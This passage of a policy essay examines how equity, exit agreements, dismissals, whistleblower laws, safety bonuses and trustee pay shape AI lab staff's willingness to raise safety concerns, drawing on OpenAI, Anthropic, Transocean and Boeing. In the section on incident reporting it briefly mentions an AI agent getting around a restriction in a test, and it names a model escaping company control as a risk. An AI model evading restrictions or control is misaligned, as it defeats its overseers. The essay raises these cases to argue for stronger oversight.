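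OpenAI had a reasonable argument for that third group. The law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information. That information had included unannounced negotiations with Microsoft, and OpenAI did not want competitors to see it. But this argument doesn't justify a lower limit for former employees who had retired or joined a charity.

OpenAI dropped most of these rules in June 2024, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. The company set the same limit on share sales for current and former staff, let people who worked for competitors take part, and promised not to enforce the clause on forced buybacks. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. OpenAI also didn't say whether former staff could join its donation rounds, in which employees could give equity to charity.

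It is hard to tell how much criticism the exit agreements had suppressed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed them, and found only five who had publicly said they were free of the agreement. But silence can have other causes. One former employee was released from the non-disparagement clause, noticed that the secrecy clause still seemed to apply, and said nothing publicly until the company gave permission. Others may have had no complaints.

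Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation nonprofit METR, described her experience in a reply to the post. She had signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, and she sold all her equity in the company in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and it hadn't occurred to her that the company could take her equity. She thought the agreement had probably influenced her anyway, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who honors what she signs.

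Barnes thought other pressures on researchers were stronger. Confidentiality agreements cover anything they saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. A company can also be less willing to collaborate with its critics, or make life harder for their friends who still work there. This is one person's account of her own motives, and the experiments on bias give some reason to doubt such accounts. If she is right, OpenAI's reversal removed the most outrageous pressure on its former staff but left stronger ones in place.

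Like OpenAI, Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements, though apparently without threatening vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

### The staff against the board

OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on individual departing employees. Equity may also have helped turn almost the whole staff against the board in November 2023.

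On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors voted to remove him. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder with equity, but the other three were outsiders who held none, which was supposed to make them independent.

When Altman was dismissed, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation earlier that year. His dismissal put the sale in doubt.

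Within three days, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive. Altman returned within five days, two of the three outside directors left, and the share sale went ahead.

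Unvested equity normally makes it expensive for staff to leave, so a threat of mass resignation would not have been very believable without Microsoft's offer to hire everyone and match their pay. Staff who stayed without Altman might lose the share sale and much of the company's value, whereas Microsoft would make up at least part of what they gave up by leaving together. If the directors kept Altman out, they might be left governing a company with hardly any employees.

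One signature among 700 was also very unlikely to decide the outcome, like one vote in Dal Bó's model of a committee, so an employee who privately agreed with the board could sign without much guilt. Refusing, however, meant being one of a few dozen people who had visibly let their colleagues down.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the staff preferred to work at a conventional startup, partly because it would make their equity worth millions. Helen Toner, one of the outside directors who lost their seats, gave a more mixed explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said staff had come to believe that either Altman would return at once or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their teams and their work. She added that some feared what Altman would do to people who hadn't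 supported him.

Some evidence goes against a purely financial explanation. OpenAI had only about 375 employees in January 2023, so more than half the staff had been there less than a year. If the two-year holding rule from the 2025 offer already applied, these newer employees couldn't have sold any shares in this offer. They signed anyway, although they still had reason to care about the company's future value.

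The board's conduct may explain the signatures as much as money does. The board asked hundreds of people to accept the loss of a popular leader, and perhaps of their employer, without telling them why, so even someone with no equity could reasonably have signed. Since money, loyalty and fear of collapse were all reasons to want Altman back, the number of signatures doesn't show how much equity contributed.

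The crisis shows that financially independent directors can still lose because almost everyone below them has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar problem if the directors they elect tried to remove a chief executive whom the staff supported. A board in that position would do well to avoid acting just before a large share sale and to have an explanation ready for the staff on the first day.

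### Leaving before the equity vests

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Free Press Journal reports that he had worked there for four months, and that employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been $8 million over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months, another two months of work would have earned him $1 million in equity.

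Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity doesn't stop everyone from leaving and speaking out. It is much weaker evidence of how many people equity does stop, because those who wait for the next vesting date before speaking out, or decide in the meantime not to, attract no attention. Coxon also said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He gave up money to warn about the direction of the industry, not to reveal something the company had hidden.

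Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his former employer. At Stanford in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why he hadn't given them up. "I like money, bro," he replied, and agreed that it was "blood money". According to NDTV, he has not disclosed how much equity he holds and has said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything.

Coxon's OpenAI shares don't explain his warning, although they make him easy to criticise. Slowing down AI development would probably make OpenAI less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. He also accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, whereas someone protecting OpenAI shares might have criticised only Anthropic. The shares may have made it easier for him to resign, because people with other wealth can better afford to lose a grant.

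They do leave him somewhat dependent on OpenAI. Until the company goes public, he will probably need a tender offer to sell, and its promise to treat former staff equally is only two years old. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI would exclude him, but a more cautious person in his position might worry that criticising the company would get them left out of the next tender offer.

### The dismissals of October 2026

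Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal.

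The investigators suspected that the leak came from Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who had weighed the arguments for paying evaluators in cash. METR had hired him to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that work. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

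KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the researchers were given different reasons for being fired. Korbak was told it was for the way he had communicated with METR, Balesni for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang for opening an executive's email. Wang said she had opened the email by mistake and reported it at once, and had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier. Balesni called the official reasons a pretext.

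OpenAI denies this. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from the company's research leaders. They wrote that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not say what the breach was, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

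Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably investigate a leak about the design of its models, and caring about safety doesn't excuse employees who break the rules. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of open criticism. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak saying publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But the company has asked the public to trust an accusation it won't describe, against three people who had been pressing it for more outside scrutiny.

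Neither side appears to have said what equity the three held or what happened to it. Korbak and Balesni joined in 2025 or later, so a large part of their equity had probably not vested and would normally have lapsed. OpenAI's May 2024 promise should protect any vested equity, although the older documents allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of people it dismissed. There is no evidence that OpenAI used equity to punish the three or buy their silence, and all of them have publicly criticised the company since.

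The dismissals could still keep other people quiet, even if no one at OpenAI intended to frighten anybody. Suppose a colleague with $8 million in unvested equity now believes that talking to an outside evaluator adds two percentage points to the chance of dismissal. The expected cost of that conversation is $160,000. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the open letter, in which the three said that employees no longer knew where they stood.

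Vague rules make this worse, because people who can't tell which contacts are allowed will avoid some that are. OpenAI could publish clear rules for talking to outside evaluators without discussing the three dismissals.

### Voting shares that staff lose by joining a competitor

Anthropic's prospectus introduced a class of employee shares, Class E, that holders lose if they join a competitor, as Rijo reports. The rule resembles OpenAI's old treatment of former staff, except that Class E shares have no financial value, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes. They carry votes on certain special matters, and thezvi found that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

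An employee who leaves for a competitor therefore loses influence over Anthropic but no money. Keeping the votes is a weak reason to stay, and a company can sensibly object to a competitor's staff voting on its affairs. Losing them might matter more to someone who pledged a fortune and hoped to keep the company to its mission. The reported rule applies to joining a competitor, not to criticism, so an employee who left to write about Anthropic's failings would apparently not lose the shares for doing so.

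### Promises and laws against retaliation

Four kinds of protection now exist or are under discussion. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| | Who is covered | For what | Is lost equity made good? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promises | Current and former staff, except those with mutual non-disparagement terms | Criticism, but not revealing confidential information | Vested equity is safe; nothing for unvested equity | Company policy since 2024 |
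| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, made to state or federal authorities or certain people in the company | Not mentioned | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Back pay and damages, without naming equity | Pending in Congress |
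| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants | Reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and sometimes public disclosure | Full compensation, under each country's law | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

OpenAI made its promises quickly, and they helped people whom no law would have helped. But a company can change its promises. Barnes pointed out that her exit agreement could be altered only in writing signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether OpenAI's email was legally binding. A judge might well hold the company to it anyway, and suing a former employee over fair criticism would be terrible publicity.

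SB 53 covers few people and protects few kinds of disclosure. Coxon worked on training models, so he probably wouldn't have counted as a covered employee, and the law doesn't protect social media posts in any case. The three dismissed researchers are more likely to be covered, but SB 53 would not protect what they told METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. They would have to rely on concerns they raised inside the company and show that these contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

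That rule on proof is valuable because retaliation is usually very hard to show. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody outside the company could establish which account is true.

SB 53, California's flagship AI law, may not last in its present form. In a podcast episode published in the autumn, Wiblin said Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of it. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that part of the draft. It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower protection would survive.

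The proposed federal act would cover more people. In a 2024 open letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared were legal. The bill would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger was legal. It would only protect reports to the authorities, Congress or people inside the company, so it would not cover Kokotajlo's public warnings.

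Its main remedies are reinstatement, double back pay and damages. How much they are worth depends on whether a court counts equity as pay. Suppose a company dismisses an evaluator who has a salary of $400,000 a year and $4 million in equity due to vest over the next two years, and the case lasts those two years. Double back pay on the salary alone is $1.6 million, which is $3.2 million less than the evaluator would have earned by staying. If equity counts, the award is $9.6 million. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that defines pay to include equity, valued at its price on the day of the judgment or the day it would have vested, whichever is higher.

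The bill's prospects are uncertain. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Grassley, a Republican, will no longer lead the Senate Judiciary Committee.

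European law offers the most generous protection on paper. It requires full compensation, makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation, and prevents contracts from waiving these rights. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act on their report or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of listed laws, and an employee in San Francisco would struggle to use it against an American employer. It could help someone in a developer's Dublin or Paris office, but that person may know less about the decisions made in California.

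## Bonuses tied to safety

Laws against retaliation limit what people lose by raising a concern. A developer could also pay its staff for being careful, much as it pays them for the company's success. Drilling, aircraft and software companies have tried versions of this, and economists have a well-known argument for why it often disappoints.

### Paying for more than one task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that many employers pay a fixed wage, even when they can measure output well, because most jobs involve several tasks and only some are easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test results will probably get more teaching of what is on the test and less effort to develop curiosity or clear writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

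In the simplest version of the model, an employee has two tasks and earns

w = s + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where s is the salary, x₁ measures output, x₂ measures care, and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates. Each measure equals the employee's effort on that task plus some random error. The employee puts more effort into a task until the next bit of effort costs them as much, in tiredness or lost free time, as the bonus pays. If effort on output makes effort on care more costly, then a higher b₁ draws effort away from care.

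Suppose the company can't measure care at all, so it can't pay a bonus for it. If its measure of output is exact, the best bonus on output is

b₁ = value of an hour of output − value of an hour of care × hours of care lost per extra hour of output

Errors in measuring output reduce the best bonus further, because employees dislike pay that depends on luck and want a higher salary to compensate. If care is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why contracts for home improvements rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since the homeowner can easily check the date but not the quality of the work.

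The argument depends on the assumption that people on a fixed salary will do a reasonable amount of good work. That assumption seems plausible for safety researchers who worry about the technology themselves.

### When a safety bonus reduces care

A company might prefer to keep a strong bonus for output and balance it with a safety bonus. Whether this works depends on how the company measures safety.

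On a fixed salary, a hypothetical engineer spends 20 hours a week building a model, 16 hours testing it carefully for dangerous behaviour, and 4 hours on quick tests that never find anything. An hour of building is worth $1,000 to the company, and an hour of careful testing is worth $2,500. For every $100 an hour in bonus pay for one activity, the engineer spends three more hours a week on it and one hour less on each of the other two.

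A company that measures safety by counting completed tests might pay engineers a $50 bonus for each one. An engineer who can complete one test an hour working carefully, or four working quickly, would then earn $50 an hour in bonuses for careful testing and $200 an hour for quick testing.

| Bonus | Hours of building | Hours of careful testing | Tests completed | Weekly gain over a fixed salary |
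|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 32 | $0 |
| $100 per hour of building | 23 | 15 | 27 | $350 |
| $400 per hour of building | 32 | 12 | 12 | –$400 |
| $400 per hour of building and $50 per test | 29.5 | 11.5 | 33.5 | –$3,688 |

(The last column subtracts what the change in workload costs the engineer, since the company has to make up for that in salary. The cost is half of each hourly bonus rate times the change in hours, added up.)

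Adding the safety bonus to the strong output bonus nearly triples the number of tests but slightly reduces careful testing, because quick tests are a better way to earn the safety bonus. The board would probably think the change a success because the number of tests rises. Cutting the output bonus to $100 instead of adding the safety bonus gives the company three more hours of careful testing. The best output bonus rate is about $167 according to the formula, because each extra hour of building displaces a third of an hour of careful testing.

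A better measure would change the result. If quick tests took half as long as careful ones, rather than a quarter as long, the same safety bonus would add half an hour of careful testing.

At an AI developer, the strongest reward for output is usually equity, though it isn't called a bonus. An evaluator with $8 million in shares gains $80,000 when the price rises by 1%, more than a $50,000 safety bonus. Paying evaluators in cash, as Scholl proposes, would lower the model's b₁ (the reward for output), and that may do more for safety than adding a b₂ (a reward for safety).

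Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend assigning easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The company can then offer a strong bonus for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the other tasks. AI developers already have separate evaluation teams, but they undo part of the benefit by giving evaluators the same equity as the people who build the models. The work also can't be fully separated, because the people who build a model make many small choices that affect its safety.

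### Transocean's best year

Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its report to shareholders for that year, the company announced "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

Transocean (2011) disclosed its full bonus formula after the stock market regulator asked for an explanation. Safety made up 25% of the executives' target bonus, split equally between an injury rate and a severity rate. The injury rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs more than minor first aid. It was 0.74 per 200,000 hours worked, against a target of 0.73, and would have earned 95% of the target payment.

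For the severity rate, managers gave each incident points according to how bad it could have been, from one for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The result was 35.4 against a target of 38, which earned 135%. Together, the two measures would have paid the executives 115% of their target bonus for safety.

The chief executive, Steven Newman, recommended paying nothing for the injury rate. The board's pay committee agreed because of the deaths, but still paid in full the half of the safety bonus tied to severity. At Newman's salary of $900,000, a full year's bonus on these terms would be about $403,000, including $152,000 for safety. The rest would be for installing new planning software, since the targets for cash flow and new rigs paid nothing.

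The committee had been stricter in the two previous years. It paid no safety bonus in 2008 because of deaths at work, and in 2009 it cancelled the executives' entire bonus after deaths in four regions within a short time. The executives therefore lost a smaller part of their bonus after the worst disaster in the company's history than after the deaths of the year before. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after widespread press coverage, the executives announced they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

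Even without these problems, the safety bonus was probably too small to matter much. Newman's target pay for 2010 was $7.2 million, including $5.4 million in long-term share awards. The safety target was worth $225,000, or about 3% of the total.

The company was also measuring the wrong kind of safety. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the disaster, distinguishes personal safety, such as avoiding falls, from process safety, which means preventing explosions and large leaks. The board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) lists several plants that had excellent injury records shortly before a disaster. BP's chief executive praised its Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in 2004, and an explosion there killed 15 workers the following March. In 2010, an explosion killed seven workers at a refinery in Washington State a few weeks after it won a national safety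 award.

The CSB's list shows that a plant can have few injuries and still be very dangerous. But the CSB picked these plants because they had disasters, so the list can't be used to estimate how often a good injury record precedes one.

BP, which had hired the Deepwater Horizon, set its staff similar goals. Their performance plans included injury rates but no goals for improving process safety. One former vice president of drilling described "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, and cut them by hundreds of millions of dollars while increasing production.

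An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewarding staff for reducing the harms that happen most often. It can easily track how often a chatbot gives offensive answers and reduce that rate with steady work. But the rate may be a poor indicator of whether the next model could escape the company's control or help someone build a biological weapon.

### Rewards for low injury counts

People can also improve a safety record by hiding what went wrong. Walter Cardin was the safety manager for a contractor at three American nuclear sites between 2004 and 2006. Claims Journal's *Jail for TVA Safety Manager for Lying About Injuries* (2013) reports that jurors at his trial heard about more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, that the company had not properly recorded. His employer received $2.5 million in safety bonuses because of the false figures. Cardin was sentenced to six and a half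 years, and World Nuclear News' *Jail sentence for falsification* reports that the contractor paid back about $6.2 million.

The contractor building a new span of San Francisco's Bay Bridge gave workers bonuses of $100 to $2,500, depending on how many hours they logged without reporting a recordable injury, according to the blog Spewing Forth (2006). The company reported an injury rate one quarter that of similar projects. California's safety regulator later concluded that the company had left out or misrecorded as many as 13 injuries, according to EHS Today's *Bay Bridge Contractor Failed to Report Injuries, Cal/OSHA Concludes* (2006). The fine was $5,790, a little more than two of the largest bonuses combined.

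The evidence that such rewards generally discourage reporting is weaker than these cases suggest. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates. Experts told GAO that these rewards probably discouraged reporting, but GAO found only two studies that had tested the idea, and neither found an effect. One relied on nurses' impressions of how often colleagues reported injuries, so it could easily have missed an effect.

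Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed 1,020 American apprentices for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Fewer than half said that people on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time. Such reporting was about half as common on sites that disciplined injured workers as on other sites, but 23% more common on sites that rewarded individuals for having no injuries. Rewards for supervisors made no difference.

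The survey doesn't show that prizes improve reporting, because sites that offer them may be better run. It suggests that punishment is the bigger danger. An AI developer that dismisses people after an incident may hear about fewer incidents, whatever its bonus plan.

Other evidence suggests that financial rewards mostly suppress reports of minor harm. In a survey of 135 plumbers and pipefitters described in ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported*, 27% had at some point failed to report an injury. Most of them said the injury was too small to report, though some workers also feared losing a safety reward. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reviews a study of farmers whose insurance premiums gave them a reason to avoid claims. Their claims fell, but injuries causing 30 or more days off work did not, as would be expected if the farmers had stopped reporting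 smaller injuries.

This is worrying for AI developers because minor incidents may be the only warning before a major one. An agent that briefly gets around a restriction in a test may do no damage, and the one engineer who notices could easily leave the incident out of a report.

### Boeing and Microsoft

Two large companies have recently given safety more weight in their bonuses. After a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft in flight in January 2024, Boeing announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft unit. Until then, financial results had counted for 75%, and safety and quality had shared the remaining 25% with other operational goals.

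Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' bonuses to cybersecurity after security failures let hackers read US officials' email. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual part of each senior executive's bonus. The board's pay committee judges each executive's performance.

Boeing's change affects a much larger share of the bonus than Microsoft's, and it lowers the weight on financial results as well as raising the weight on safety. That is closer to what follows from the economic model. Microsoft relies on the committee's judgment, which an executive can't game as easily as a count, but the committee has to be willing to withhold the money. Senior executives at both companies also hold shares, which the new formulas don't affect. It is hard to tell whether either change has made the products safer, because both companies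 changed many other things at the same time.

### What an AI developer could measure

The easiest thing to count would be evaluations finished before a release. Staff could game this as the invented engineer did, by running many quick tests or choosing tests they expect the model to pass. The early Anthropic evaluations that left out basic techniques would also have received full credit. Someone outside the team could choose the tests and thoroughly check a random sample of them, but the company would then be relying mostly on that person's judgment instead of the count.

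Incident reports are harder to interpret, because a low number can mean either that little went wrong or that few people reported problems. Rewarding fewer incidents encourages people to hide them, while rewarding more reports encourages trivial ones, which is probably less dangerous.

Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) reports that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, favours rewarding people for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses. OSHA's examples are modest, such as T-shirts for safety committee members or a party when everyone has finished their training. Small rewards like these show what the company values without giving anyone much reason to cheat. A developer could also reward managers for how quickly the board hears about an incident, but managers might then delay classifying an event as an incident.

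Faults that outsiders find are a better measure, because the developer's staff don't control the result directly. But the staff often control how much time and access the outsiders get, so a bonus based only on how few faults outsiders find would reward staff for obstructing the search.

A bonus would be harder to game by limiting outside testers' access if it rewarded the developer's team for already knowing about a high share of the faults those testers find. Suppose the team finds 40 serious faults in a model, and outside testers working separately find 20, including 10 the team already knew about. The team seems to catch about half of the faults, so the model probably has around 80, including 30 that neither group has found.

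The team could still steer the testers towards areas it had already searched, or argue that the faults it missed weren't serious. The estimate of 80 may also be too low, since some faults are hard for everyone to find.

A deadline missed for safety reasons is some evidence that someone put safety before money. But if the company paid bonuses for these delays, managers could set dates they never expected to meet, or describe ordinary engineering delays as safety work. A year without safety delays could mean that the company planned well or that it ignored every warning. The board should ask which is true, but the number of delays alone is a poor basis for pay.

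All four measures would probably be more informative if bonuses didn't depend on them automatically. A developer could still collect them and let directors with no stake in the launch consider them when setting pay. Transocean's committee had this kind of discretion and used it timidly, so the choice of directors matters at least as much as that of measures. Paying part of the bonus several years later would also give hidden faults time to appear.

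### Promotion and prestige

Some of the strongest rewards, such as promotion and prestige, are informal. Researchers told Reuters in 2026 that AI labs celebrate people who build things more than people who urge caution. This is understandable because people can see a successful launch but not a disaster that a cautious colleague prevented. In the model, promotion and prestige add to b₁ even if nobody's contract includes a bonus.

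The carpenters' survey suggests how much these informal rewards and penalties matter. In it, 150 apprentices knew of colleagues who had used their private health insurance for a work injury instead of claiming through the employer's scheme. When Lipscomb and colleagues asked why, 64% said people who claimed were viewed unfavourably or feared being laid off, while only 37% mentioned discipline or losing a prize. One apprentice wrote that "if you get hurt you're looking for a new job", based on experience with many companies.

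AI researchers are much harder to replace than construction workers, so the fear of losing a job probably affects them less. But researchers care a great deal about their reputation among colleagues, and a developer can't offset that concern with a safety bonus if everyone knows that promotions go to people who launched something.

A developer could instead make careful work more visible by announcing important faults that teams caught before release as prominently as new features, and naming the people who found them. Promotion panels could ask what each senior manager had stopped or delayed, and whether the reasoning was good given what the manager knew at the time. Judging the reasoning matters because most warnings are never tested, and a manager who delays a release that later turns out to be safe may still have made the right decision.

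Celebrating teams for finding faults would also bias them, leading them to look for dramatic faults and neglect routine checks that usually find nothing. That seems a smaller problem than rewarding people mainly for launching.

### Awards for growth

The largest pay awards go to executives and tend to depend on growth. SpaceX, which also develops AI, paid Elon Musk a salary of $54,080 in 2025. According to The Straits Times, it has promised him shares with extra voting power if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars.

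An award that pays only above a certain company value can encourage more risk than ordinary shares do. Suppose a company worth $6 trillion can follow a cautious plan that will certainly take it to $7 trillion, or a risky plan with an even chance of $8 trillion or $3 trillion. On average, shareholders would gain $1 trillion from the cautious plan and lose $500 billion from the risky one. But only the risky plan could trigger an award that requires a value of $7.5 trillion. Musk has a strong reason to avoid such a gamble because he already owns so many SpaceX shares, but a hired executive with few other shares might not.

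A board that can make pay depend on a million people living on Mars could also make pay depend on safety. For example, it could withhold a growth award unless independent evaluators confirmed that the company had followed its own safety policy throughout the period. The board would then not have to set a separate payment for each test or report. But the larger the award, the more reason an executive would have to influence the evaluators or weaken the policy beforehand.

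The reported conditions for the Amodeis' 2026 awards at Anthropic include no measure of safety. A safety bonus would hardly affect their finances. Their salaries doubled to $1.4 million each in July 2026, but each holds more than 230 million shares and so gains over $2.3 million, more than a year's salary, whenever the share price rises by one cent. A bonus worth a year's salary could make a real difference to a product manager with modest equity and a launch date to meet.

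## Directors, trustees, advisers and outside evaluators

Several of the remedies so far depend on someone with no stake in the launch, such as a director who decides whether managers have earned a bonus, or an outsider who chooses the tests. Owning no shares is only part of being independent, though. It helps to ask four questions about anyone whose job is to check an AI developer:

- Who pays them?
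- Who appoints them, and who can remove them?
- Who controls the information they receive?
- What do they hope for next?

One weakness in an overseer's position can be enough to make its strengths irrelevant. For example, a retired judge who owns no shares, cannot be dismissed and wants nothing from the company will not stop a dangerous release unless someone tells them about it.

### Anthropic's trustees

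Anthropic's trustees have the least conflict of interest over pay. Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that each receives $400,000 a year in cash and that the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, receives another $25,000. Their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or on anything the company does, and they may not buy or hold its shares. A 10% fall in the share price, which would cost a founder about $2 billion, therefore costs a trustee nothing.

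A large fixed fee can also create some dependence. Suppose a trustee paid $400,000 a year expects to serve for another four years, and so has $1.6 million still to come. If opposing the company's management raises the chance of losing the post by ten percentage points, the trustee's expected loss is $160,000. That is two-thirds of the $240,000 that the hypothetical evaluator with $8 million in equity stood to lose by giving a warning. Shah's main job is running a global health charity, and that fee probably matters more to people who work for charities and universities than to a technology executive.

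The effect of a trustee's fee depends partly on who decides whether the trustee keeps receiving it. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, trustees were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If that is still the rule, management can't simply decline to renew a troublesome trustee. The fee mainly gives trustees a reason to stay on good terms with each other, which may discourage a lone dissenter. A single longer term or a smaller fee would weaken that pressure, although a smaller fee might also attract people who put in less time.

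Anthropic paid the trust itself $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. At current rates, fees for five trustees would have come to at most about $1.5 million over that period, so much of the rest presumably went to staff, lawyers and other advisers. A trust with its own staff relies less on the company's account of events. It is unclear who sets the amount, and a cut would hurt the trustees' work even if their own fees were protected.

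Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of a later appointment. Consulting the company makes sense because it may know of conflicts of interest that the trustees don't, but it is hard to tell how much influence this gives the company.

Only Shah remains of the original five trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. One seat is empty. Before Stubbs joined, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston said the trust seemed to cover foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. thezvi similarly thinks it looks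 like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds affect their information as well as their priorities, because someone who can't judge a technical argument has to trust somebody who can, and many of the people who best understand Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, held the empty seat until August 2026, when he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he treated the company leniently to get the job, and an executive who understands the trust may be useful. But every remaining trustee now knows that such a move is possible. If a trustee saw a 10% chance of an executive post with $10 million in equity (both numbers are invented), that prospect would be worth $1 million on average, or two and a half years of fees. The ban on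 holding shares doesn't address this incentive, but limits on later employment could.

### The directors they elect

The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but they don't run the company or approve its models. The directors they elect will own shares. Under a policy the company adopted in September 2026, each outside director is to receive $100,000 a year in cash and, starting with the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock. Chairing a committee adds $30,000.

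A director who keeps four of these awards at a steady share price will hold $1.3 million in stock and would lose $130,000 if the price then fell by 10%. That loss would be trivial for Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix and the lead independent director, but it might not be for everyone the trust could elect.

When Anthropic explained in 2023 why it needed a trust, it listed the ways ordinary corporate law makes directors favour stockholders. One was that companies often pay directors in stock, "which helps to align their incentives with the financial interests of stockholders". Anthropic now plans to pay the trust's directors in stock too. Paying them in cash instead would cost about $1.3 million a year.

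One argument for stock awards is that a public benefit corporation still has to consider its stockholders, and a director who owns no stock may care too little about whether the business survives. But stockholders already elect three directors, with the founders holding just over half the votes, so it would make more sense to pay those three in stock and the trust's four in cash.

Outsiders cannot easily tell even how many directors the trust has actually chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston tried to identify them and concluded that the company was probably counting its president, Daniela Amodei. If so, the trust's appointees, who are supposed to balance the founders' interests, include a founder.

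Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board seats. The audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

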